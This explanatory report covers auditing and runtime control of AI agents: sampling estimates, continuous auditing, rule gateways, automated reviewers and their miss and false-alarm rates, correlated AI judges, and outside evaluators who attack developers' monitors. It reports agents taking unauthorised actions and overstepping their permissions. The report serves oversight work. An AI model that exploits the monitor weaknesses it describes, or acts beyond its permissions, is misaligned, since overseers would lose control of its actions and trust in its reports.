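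This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. It is unbiased because a breach with selection probability π adds 1/π to the estimate with probability π, so it adds 1 on average. A single day's estimate can still be misleading. About one day in twelve, the reviewers would also find one of the eight other breaches, and the estimate would be 95 higher. Over many days, the estimate would average 48.

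The method works only if every action has a known chance of selection greater than zero. If reviewers look only at actions that software has flagged, they can't estimate how many breaches the software missed, however they weight the results. Reviewing even a small random sample of unflagged actions would make an estimate possible.

Stratification also helps with small groups of people. In one of deVadoss's examples, a system fails 15 per cent of the time for a group that makes up 1 per cent of its cases, and 2 per cent of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases would still have an 85 per cent chance of finding the system within a 5 per cent limit. An auditor needs 312 cases from the group to judge the system's performance for that group properly, and a simple random sample would need about 31,200 cases to include that many. An auditor who can identify the group in the logs could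 sample it directly.

An auditor who gives separate verdicts on many groups needs more checks of each group, because every verdict is another chance of a false pass. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5 per cent across ten groups, the auditor can allow a risk of 0.5 per cent for each. In the example, each group would then need about 53,000 clean checks instead of 30,000.

### From annual to continuous auditing

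A point-in-time audit assesses a system once, as of a certain date. A periodic audit repeats the assessment at set intervals, typically every six to twelve months according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and compares it with set limits constantly or at short intervals.

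The interval between audits determines how long a fault can last. If a fault that causes 48 breaches a day starts at a random moment, an annual audit will come six months later on average, after about 8,800 breaches. A weekly audit will come after about 170, and an hourly one after a single breach. These figures assume that the audit detects the fault. Stopping an action in progress would require real-time blocking controls, which continuous auditing doesn't provide.

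Software that reads every record also removes sampling error, but it can still miss breaches and raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions in the example, people would have to deal with 480 false alarms a day, ten for every breach.

Continuous auditing comes from accounting. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that continuously drew figures from a large billing system, compared them with the values auditors expected, and alerted the auditors to discrepancies. Billing suits this method because software can recalculate a bill from the calls and the price list. It is harder to calculate whether a supply contract authorises a translation. *AuditMAI* (2024) traced continuous AI auditing to its financial counterpart and found that the AI version still lacked clear standards, requirements and technical tools.

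The European project EU-SEC developed certification for cloud services based on continuous auditing, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *White Paper released within the EU-SEC project* (2019) explains. A later cloud project, MEDINA, built a prototype that gathers and evaluates evidence and manages the issuing and revocation of security certificates, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

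### A certificate that new evidence can revoke

ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, adapted this approach to AI in January 2026. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* specifies a method called CABCA. ETSI intends CABCA to help providers meet duties such as monitoring after release, though the AI Act does not require them to use it.

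The organisation first compiles the requirements that apply to its system. It then translates them into measurements with thresholds, in a document that software can read. After that, a cycle of four steps begins:

1. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and samples of the system's output, and takes the measurements.
2. It compares the results with the thresholds and identifies deviations.
3. It produces a report and updates the system's conformity status.
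4. The organisation corrects any problems, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

A cycle can start on a schedule, when the organisation deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly. The organisation may assess itself, use an independent assessor or seek a certificate. A certification body could connect its own software to the evidence and maintain a "living certificate", which it would renew or revoke as new results arrive. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the correctness of its decisions.

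This partly solves the problem of updates. The example organisation's agents take 30,000 actions in an hour and a half, so software that reads them all could soon gather new evidence to replace what an update had made obsolete. But those actions would have to be typical of the agents' work, and a model that mishandles month-end reports could pass an audit on any other day.

In ETSI's worked example, which resembles the organisation's data rule, a fictional company has an AI assistant that summarises customers' support requests. Every week, and whenever the company deploys a new model, software scans the assistant's output and logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers. The company tolerates personal data in up to 0.5 per cent of entries, partly because the scanner raises false alarms. In the sample report, the rate is 0.3 per cent and the system is marked "conformant".

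The report doesn't state how many entries the software scanned. If it found three leaks in 1,000 entries, the true rate could be almost 0.8 per cent, so the company could not be confident of meeting its own threshold. It could be confident if the software found 30 leaks in 10,000 entries. Elsewhere, the specification calls for organisations to identify sources of uncertainty and suggests confidence intervals, but the example omits them.

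The 0.5 per cent threshold is also generous. In the example organisation, it would allow 2,400 leaks a day, fifty times the assumed number. The fictional company also marks its statement of requirements and its scanning method as confidential. People affected by the system would receive public summaries, and might never learn from them that "conformant" allows one entry in 200 to contain personal data.

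So far, trials provide little evidence about agents. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) applied the method to a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. The trial illustrates how to turn written guidelines into measurements. But a system that only answers questions doesn't send files or delegate work to other companies' agents, so its records are much simpler than an agent's. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the framework to general-purpose models. Großmann also chairs ETSI's working group on AI, so a trial by people who didn't help develop the method would be especially useful.

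The cloud projects are also somewhat encouraging. Fabasoft, a software company and partner in EU-SEC, says the project ran case studies under real auditing conditions. However, many cloud security rules are easier to check than authorisation because they concern settings that software can read directly, such as whether a database is encrypted.

### Auditing the choice of what to measure

In its April 2026 letter to industry, Australia's financial regulator APRA criticised banks and insurers for relying on point-in-time and sample-based assurance, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees but does not accept that continuous monitoring can therefore replace such audits. Someone has to choose the measurements and thresholds before the monitoring starts, and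 if they choose badly, the software will keep producing up-to-date reports about the wrong thing.

In the example, a scanner that looks for names and phone numbers would find nothing in the overnight queries, which contain neither. It would also flag every authorised delivery address, because it detects personal data, not missing authorisation. Running it every minute instead of every week would fix neither problem. Using another AI model to check the scanner raises the same question about that model, which Brown calls the bootstrapping problem.

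Brown answers that an independent professional can audit the choice itself on a stated date. The auditor would examine whether the measurements reflect the rule, whether the thresholds are defensible and whether the organisation has the skills to run the system. This audit still covers only one point in time, but it examines something smaller and more stable than the agents' conduct. Brown runs a firm that sells such audits, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

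ETSI's specification already includes much of this. The people concerned must review and approve the measurement plan before the cycle starts, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. All documents carry version numbers, so an outsider could tell which plan was in force when the software issued a report. However, an outside auditor may "verify or formally accept" the organisation's plan, and formal acceptance could mean only a signature. The auditor could do better by planting several kinds of breach, including the overnight queries, and publishing the share the scanner caught and the date of the test.

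### Internal audit at AI companies

An internal audit function could do much of this work. This is a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most advanced models could set one up. The paper found little evidence that existing assurance covered these companies as a whole, since outside evaluators mostly test particular capabilities and safeguards.

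Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have a reason to consider how much an audit of a sample can show about continuous behaviour, because they must assign responsibility for assessing whether their management of systemic risks is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the assessment.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they quickly lose their value as models and attacks change. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and incident response, remain useful for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, stay accurate longest because these arrangements seldom change, but they can reveal almost nothing about what an agent did last night. Gomez and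 colleagues therefore favour auditing different subjects at different frequencies and see advantages in combining the levels.

They also suggest that an in-house chief auditor could bring in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. The company could limit how long outsiders have access or have them work in a secure environment. These proposals are based on auditing practice in other industries and do not show how well such a team would work at an AI company. Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at these companies in 2024, warned that it could slow releases, that qualified staff would be scarce, and that auditors might struggle to remain independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

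Experience in finance supports the concern about staff. According to Brown, APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where agents were involved. It also found that their work often lagged behind deployment. If the example organisation's auditors started three months after its agents did, they would already have 43 million actions to account for.

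## Can rules be applied while the system acts?

Runtime enforcement is meant to prevent breaches, whereas audits find them afterwards. Software intercepts each action an agent proposes, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it, delays it or passes it to a person. For instance, an agent in the example organisation would have to email a file to a supplier through a gateway, which would send the file only if the check found no problem.

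The check has to run outside the agent. An instruction such as "never send personal data" makes a leak less likely, but an agent that ignores the instruction can still send the data.

Access control, which gives each agent a list of permitted actions and refuses all others, is an old form of runtime enforcement. Its weakness is that it usually ignores what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that handles complaints needs permission to read customer files and send email, but together these permissions allow it to leak a file.

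### Rules about sequences

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose applying rules to an agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken on a task so far. They write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path, s* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant actions by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. Access control is the special case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action, and is always 0 or 1.

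The software then combines the results of all the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the risks are independent, the score v is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. The software allows an action with a low score. If the score is high, it blocks the action and ends the task. For scores in between, it pauses the task to give the agent a hint or ask a person. Because many small risks can add up (ten rules that each return 0.1 give a score of 0.65), Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done.

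The overnight queries from the earlier example show why the path matters. Suppose the organisation has 200,000 customers, and its rule treats a set of details as personal data if fewer than ten customers match it. An agent sends three details about one customer to the analysis service:

| Detail in the query | Customers who match this detail | Customers who match everything sent so far | Decision |
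|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 2,500 | 2,500 | Allow |
| Postcode | 900 | 11 | Allow |
| Occupation | 40 | 1 | Block |

Software that checked each query separately would allow all three, because at least 40 customers match each detail. Software that checks the queries as a sequence would block the last one, leaving the analysis service with a description that fits eleven people. This software only needs to keep a running list of the details each recipient already has about each customer, so it doesn't have to reread the whole night's log each time.

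This list belongs in the shared record Σ, because three agents might each send one query, and no single path would then contain the breach. The organisation must also decide how long to keep the list. If it cleared the list every night, the same queries spread over three nights would pass.

A harder limit is that the method works only within one organisation. When the supplier's agent sends a customer's name to a translation service, the request never passes through the organisation's gateway, so the gateway cannot check it. Kaptein and colleagues leave rules that span several organisations for future work.

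Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, although a company they are affiliated with is building such a system. The system's scores indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody yet has enough data to turn them into measured probabilities. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean different things in two organisations, so the scores are unsuitable as a common benchmark for now.

The paper's rule against data leaks is also rather crude. It gives every data source a sensitivity level and scores each outgoing message by dividing the highest level the agent has read during the task by the maximum possible level. After reading a complaint at level 3 of 5, an agent would score 0.6 for any message it sends, even one asking for a supplier's opening hours. Counting the sensitive details in each message is more precise, but someone has to decide which details are sensitive.

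### What software can express

Most rule software can only permit or forbid an action. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built a prototype that can also handle duties, exceptions and conflicts between rules. (Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission.) The example organisation could write its data rule like this:

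| Type of statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | No agent may send personal data outside the organisation. |
| Permission | An agent may send a customer's name and address to a supplier with a current contract. |
| Priority | The permission outranks the prohibition. |
| Obligation | The agent must enter each such transfer in a register within an hour. |
| Waiver | The agent need not make an entry if the customer requested the transfer. |

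The prototype also handles categories, so once someone classifies genetic test results as health data, every rule about health data covers them. This could reduce disagreement between assessors. If a published list specified whether postcodes are personal data, every gateway using it would treat them the same way. People could still argue about the list, but they would do so once and in public.

In early measurements, the prototype made each decision in under 10 milliseconds, fast enough for an organisation whose agents act five or six times a second. It only simulated credential checks, so a real system would have to do more work.

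Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. The software can block a forbidden transfer, but it can't make an agent fill in the register. It can only record the deadline and raise an alarm if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues suggest requiring a signed receipt from whoever was supposed to receive the notice, so that the agent's own report is not the only evidence.

Written rules also help against "authority creep", in which an organisation gradually relaxes an agent's limits until a cautious pilot project is making high-stakes decisions that nobody approved. If a limit is part of a versioned rule, raising it requires a change that auditors can find.

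Some standards are hard to apply this way. Proportionality, for example, requires that a measure go no further than its purpose justifies. Suppose an agent sends a repair company a customer's entire complaint history when the product's serial number would have been enough. The recipient has a contract and the purpose is legitimate, but the transfer still seems excessive. If the fault comes and goes, though, the history could help the engineer, and sending it might not be excessive.

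A programmer could replace proportionality with a limit of five fields per transfer. But an agent could then comply while sending five unnecessary fields, or breach the limit by sending six necessary ones. Software of this kind needs its conditions specified in advance, whereas judging proportionality involves weighing considerations that may become apparent only in the particular case. The same is true of applying words such as "reasonable", and of the AI Act's requirement that oversight be "commensurate" with risk.

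An organisation can still encode the routine cases, for example by listing the fields an ordinary repair requires, and send the rest to a person. It should publish the list as well as the principle. If it promises proportionate transfers but its gateway only counts fields, the declared rule differs from the rule in force, which is the failure of congruence that Fuller described.

### Testing an automated reviewer

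An AI model can judge requests that no fixed rule anticipates. In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files skip the automated reviewer. A fast filter allows or flags each of the other actions, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the verdict.

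To measure how well a reviewer works, a developer needs cases that people have already judged. Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and the 52 real oversteps mentioned earlier. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of real oversteps that got through from about 7 to 17 per cent. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

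With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Results also depend heavily on the choice of cases, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much lower catch rate on deliberately ambiguous ones. People may disagree about the labels, as the legally trained assessors did about compliance with the AI Act. Several people should therefore label each case independently, and the test's owner should publish how often they disagreed.

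### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the example organisation installs a reviewer that catches 89 per cent of breaches, as auto mode did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly flags an assumed 1 per cent of harmless actions. The reviewer would catch about 43 of the day's 48 breaches and miss about five. It would also flag about 4,800 of the 479,952 harmless actions, so people would receive about 4,840 flagged actions a day, more than 99 per cent of them harmless.

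This follows from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of all actions that are breaches, c the share of breaches the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags, the probability that a flagged action is a breach is:

cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

With b = 0.0001, c = 0.89 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.9 per cent. Breaches are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more alarms than the breaches do. Anthropic's measured rates give a similar picture:

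| Reviewer | Breaches caught per day | Breaches missed | False alarms | Harmless share of flagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% caught, 1% false alarms | 43 | 5 | 4,800 | 99.1% |
| Anthropic's full check (83%, 0.4%) | 40 | 8 | 1,920 | 98.0% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (93%, 8.5%) | 45 | 3 | 40,800 | 99.9% |

These rates come from programming work, so they only illustrate what might happen with customer data. For half of the flagged actions to be real breaches, a reviewer that catches 89 per cent of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000.

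The volume is manageable. Each of the twenty reviewers would receive 242 flagged actions a day and could spend two minutes on each, whereas checking all 480,000 actions would take 1,000 people. The reviewers would also see nearly nine breaches in every thousand items instead of one in ten thousand, but that may still be too few to keep them alert. If they recognised only 13.6 per cent of the breaches, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would miss 37 of the 43.

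The default response to a flagged action is therefore very important. If a person's approval releases the action, inattentive reviewers undo most of the benefit of flagging it. In auto mode, a block normally stands and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt. The example organisation could do the same and ask people to decide only when the agent found no other way.

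### When AI judges AI

An obvious objection is that using AI to check AI is circular, which is Brown's bootstrapping problem again.

A panel of several models may add little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their majority answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

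Kohli expresses this as an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine models therefore gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models to the panel could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

A second reviewer can still be worthwhile. If two reviewers each missed 11 per cent of breaches and their errors were independent, both would miss 1.2 per cent, or about one breach every two days. With an error correlation of 0.391, both would miss 5 per cent, or 2.4 breaches a day, which is four times as many but still less than half of what one reviewer would miss. But if either reviewer could flag an action, false alarms would rise from 4,800 to about 7,700 a day. The correlation may also differ for agents' actions, since Kohli tested models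 on short texts.

Pairing an AI reviewer with a fixed rule may work better than pairing it with another AI model. For example, software that counts the details already sent about a customer shares no training with the reviewer, so it's likely to fail on different cases.

Models may also be lenient towards their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared to be their own. An organisation can reduce this problem by using a different model as the reviewer, or at least by running the review in a separate session. The reviewer should also grade records kept in external systems instead of the agent's account of what it did, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues. For an email, that would mean the mail server's copy.

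The reviewer may also start to allow actions it used to block when its developer replaces the underlying model or rewords its instructions, even though the published rule is the same. The organisation can detect this by running the reviewer on a fixed set of human-labelled cases after every change. With 500 known breaches, a fall in the catch rate from 89 to 80 per cent would raise the number of misses from about 55 to 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 52, the same fall would raise misses from about six to ten, which could be chance.

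Checking a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed is a poor substitute, because only about one in 90,000 would be a breach. The twenty reviewers would need more than nine days to check 90,000 actions.

When test cases are fixed, a developer who knows them can improve the score without improving the reviewer, so an outsider should repeat the test with cases the developer has never seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that auto mode had missed, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set that it had kept back. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught before. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were artificial, so the miss rate is a poor guide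 to ordinary use, but the improvement on the withheld set is good evidence that the changes did more than fit the known examples.

The charge of circularity is justified if an organisation has one model check another with no further checks. The charge is much weaker if people have decided the right answers for several hundred cases and an outsider has tested the reviewing model on other cases. The reviewing model's authority then rests on human judgements that anyone with access to the cases can dispute. This still doesn't help with kinds of breach that nobody thought to include.

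### Making the action wait

An organisation can slow down the action instead of speeding up the review. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people have control only if they can detect a problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The paper is mainly about how fast companies develop new models, but the argument also applies to a single action. People need minutes or hours to notice and understand a problem, so they can't oversee an action that can cause irreversible harm within a second unless the organisation delays it.

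People can notice a problem long before they understand it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents under test in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

People can control problems they foresee by writing rules in advance for software to apply, much as stock exchanges decide beforehand when trading will halt. For problems nobody foresaw, a person needs time to look at the particular case. The argument for making actions wait therefore applies to irreversible actions whose risks nobody can fully specify, not to every action.

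A rate limit is one of several ways to give people time to intervene. It caps how much an agent can do before someone notices a fault. The possible damage is roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time until discovery. If a faulty agent sends 40 messages an hour from 1 a.m. until a reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., it sends 320. With a limit of five an hour, it sends 40. But a single message could contain the whole customer database, so the limit should count customer records as well as messages.

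A holding period delays an action for a fixed time. In the earlier sampling example, the organisation's agents took 24,000 outgoing actions a day, including 40 of the 48 breaches. If the organisation held each outgoing action for an hour, about 1,000 would be waiting at any moment, far too many for the reviewers to read.

Holding only the outgoing actions that the automated reviewer flags would be much better. At the assumed rates, that would mean holding about 275 actions a day, including 36 real breaches. That is one in eight, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when people review everything the software flags. The twenty reviewers could spend 35 minutes on each action, working in shifts so that night-time messages didn't wait until morning. The software would still miss about four outgoing breaches, and the eight breaches among other actions would need separate controls.

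Organisations can also make more actions reversible. An agent can send a link instead of a file, move records to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or prepare a payment for release later in the day. The agent can then keep working while there is still time to change the decision. This protection has limits, since withdrawing a link doesn't help once the recipient has downloaded the file.

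A stop control is useful only if something triggers it. Claude Code normally returns to manual approval after its actions are repeatedly blocked, but when it runs with no user present, it ends the process instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date works even if everyone has forgotten the agent exists. But a sudden stop can also cause harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a customer's old order but not yet placed the new one.

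The organisation must also decide what happens if the checking software fails. Kaptein and colleagues say the agents should then stop wherever the law requires guaranteed controls. In the example, each hour of failure would hold up 20,000 actions, so managers would be under pressure to let the agents run unchecked. Managers can resist that pressure more easily if the organisation has already decided what to do.

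### What delay costs

Keeping review in step with action can require many more reviewers or much slower agents. Suppose people had to examine all 4,840 flagged actions a day and needed 10.8 minutes for each, the time programmers took on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect. The twenty reviewers could finish about 890 a day, leaving nearly 4,000 to join the backlog. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that developers carry into the next generation of a model, and an organisation running agents can build up the same kind of debt. To avoid it, the example organisation would have to hire about 90 more reviewers or slow its agents to 18 per cent of their normal speed.

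Delay also affects people whose messages are harmless. Holding every outgoing action for an hour would delay 23,960 legitimate actions a day to give people a chance to stop 40 breaches. That is about 600 hours of waiting for each breach, which might be reasonable for medical records but not for delivery addresses.

Waiting for approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting without it. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a security company's report of an intruder who moved between computer systems in 27 seconds. An agent that had to wait for approval before disconnecting the affected computer would be too late. Since the computer can be reconnected later, the agent could act at once and a person could review the decision afterwards. How long an action should wait depends on the harm from delay as well as the harm from a mistake.

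Competition makes even sensible delays hard to keep. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Auto mode may not be the cause, since those users chose it, but a manager whose competitors report such figures will be reluctant to add waiting time. Individual users resist delay too. 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about a type of command.

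Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI developer can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Companies that use agents are in a similar position. If the example organisation holds its messages for an hour and a competitor doesn't, customers will notice the slower replies but not the leaks the delay prevented. A rule that applied to both would remove this disadvantage, though not against companies it didn't cover. An organisation needs such a rule less if it delays fewer actions. The example organisation could probably hold 275 of its 480,000 daily actions even if its competitors held none.

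## Who should check AI developers from outside, and what should the public be told?

Even if the example organisation kept complete records, tested its automated reviewer and held risky messages for an hour, its customers would have only its word that it had done so. The companies that develop the models behind the agents ask for similar trust. They use their most capable agents internally before anyone else can, and they hold nearly all the evidence about what those agents do.

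### Why self-assessment falls short

A developer could publish its logs, but hardly anyone could use them. In 2026, Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts of its models' work to look for one kind of breach. A person reading one a minute without sleeping would need about 900 years to finish.

Some of the material also has to stay confidential. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency alone can't give the public well-founded trust, because outsiders can't see many of the important details and would need expert help to interpret them. They want independent experts to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions, as auditors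 do with company accounts. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal.

A self-assessment saves readers from going through raw logs, but the company decides what goes into it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

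In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

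The public sentence was accurate, much as the example organisation could accurately announce that 99.99 per cent of its agents' actions comply, but a reader would have been unlikely to guess 1.97 from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

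### Four levels of assurance

An outside auditor who reports finding no problems may have spent a week with documents the company selected or a year with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The levels range from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

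At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

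In the example organisation, an AAL-1 auditor might check a sample from the log that the organisation hands over. An AAL-2 auditor might also choose other records to see and interview the engineers who run the gateway. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that no agents were working outside the gateway, where they would leave no entries in the log.

The level describes how thorough the audit was, not how well the company behaved. If companies can choose their level, one with something to hide will prefer AAL-1, and a clean verdict there may look better than a competitor's mixed verdict at AAL-2. A common benchmark would therefore have to specify the audit level as well as the rule.

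### METR's pilot with four developers

METR has carried out the main practical test of this kind of assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations hard to shut down.

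METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies could not veto its publication, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Any company could withdraw silently before approving its information for release, so readers can't tell whether the four companies named were the only ones that took part. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

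METR says openly that the reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. That is understandable in a voluntary pilot, but it keeps people from comparing verdicts, so the results can't serve as a common benchmark. A customer choosing between two of these companies' agents would learn little from the report about which company controls its agents better.

### Working inside the company

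Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally. The risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and testing the finished model reveals little about those procedures.

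Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October, a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a pledge similar to Amodei's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

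On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which give a good idea of what assessing an unreleased model requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Its staff will be able to question intermediate versions of the model, read records of its training and test runs, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. They will set their own priorities, but only within this run.

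OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a test of its monitoring systems, of a kind METR proposed in October. METR staff had already spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. This evidence is useful because an outsider who defeats a monitor has found a weakness that the company's own account could easily have missed.

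Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

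This last condition guards against hearsay, but it also gives the company some control over evidence about itself. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo needs a record of the outage, and there may not be one because the monitor was off. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

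### A verdict without its evidence

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows that an outside assessor can have deep access while the public still has little to examine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

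METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

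Anthropic's stated reason for the deletions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because helping competitors speed up their research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But a company would also want to keep such information secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular deletion.

Readers can check part of the conclusion. Progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Other choices in the analysis give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. But even readers who accept all these figures can't see why METR settled on about two, or why it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

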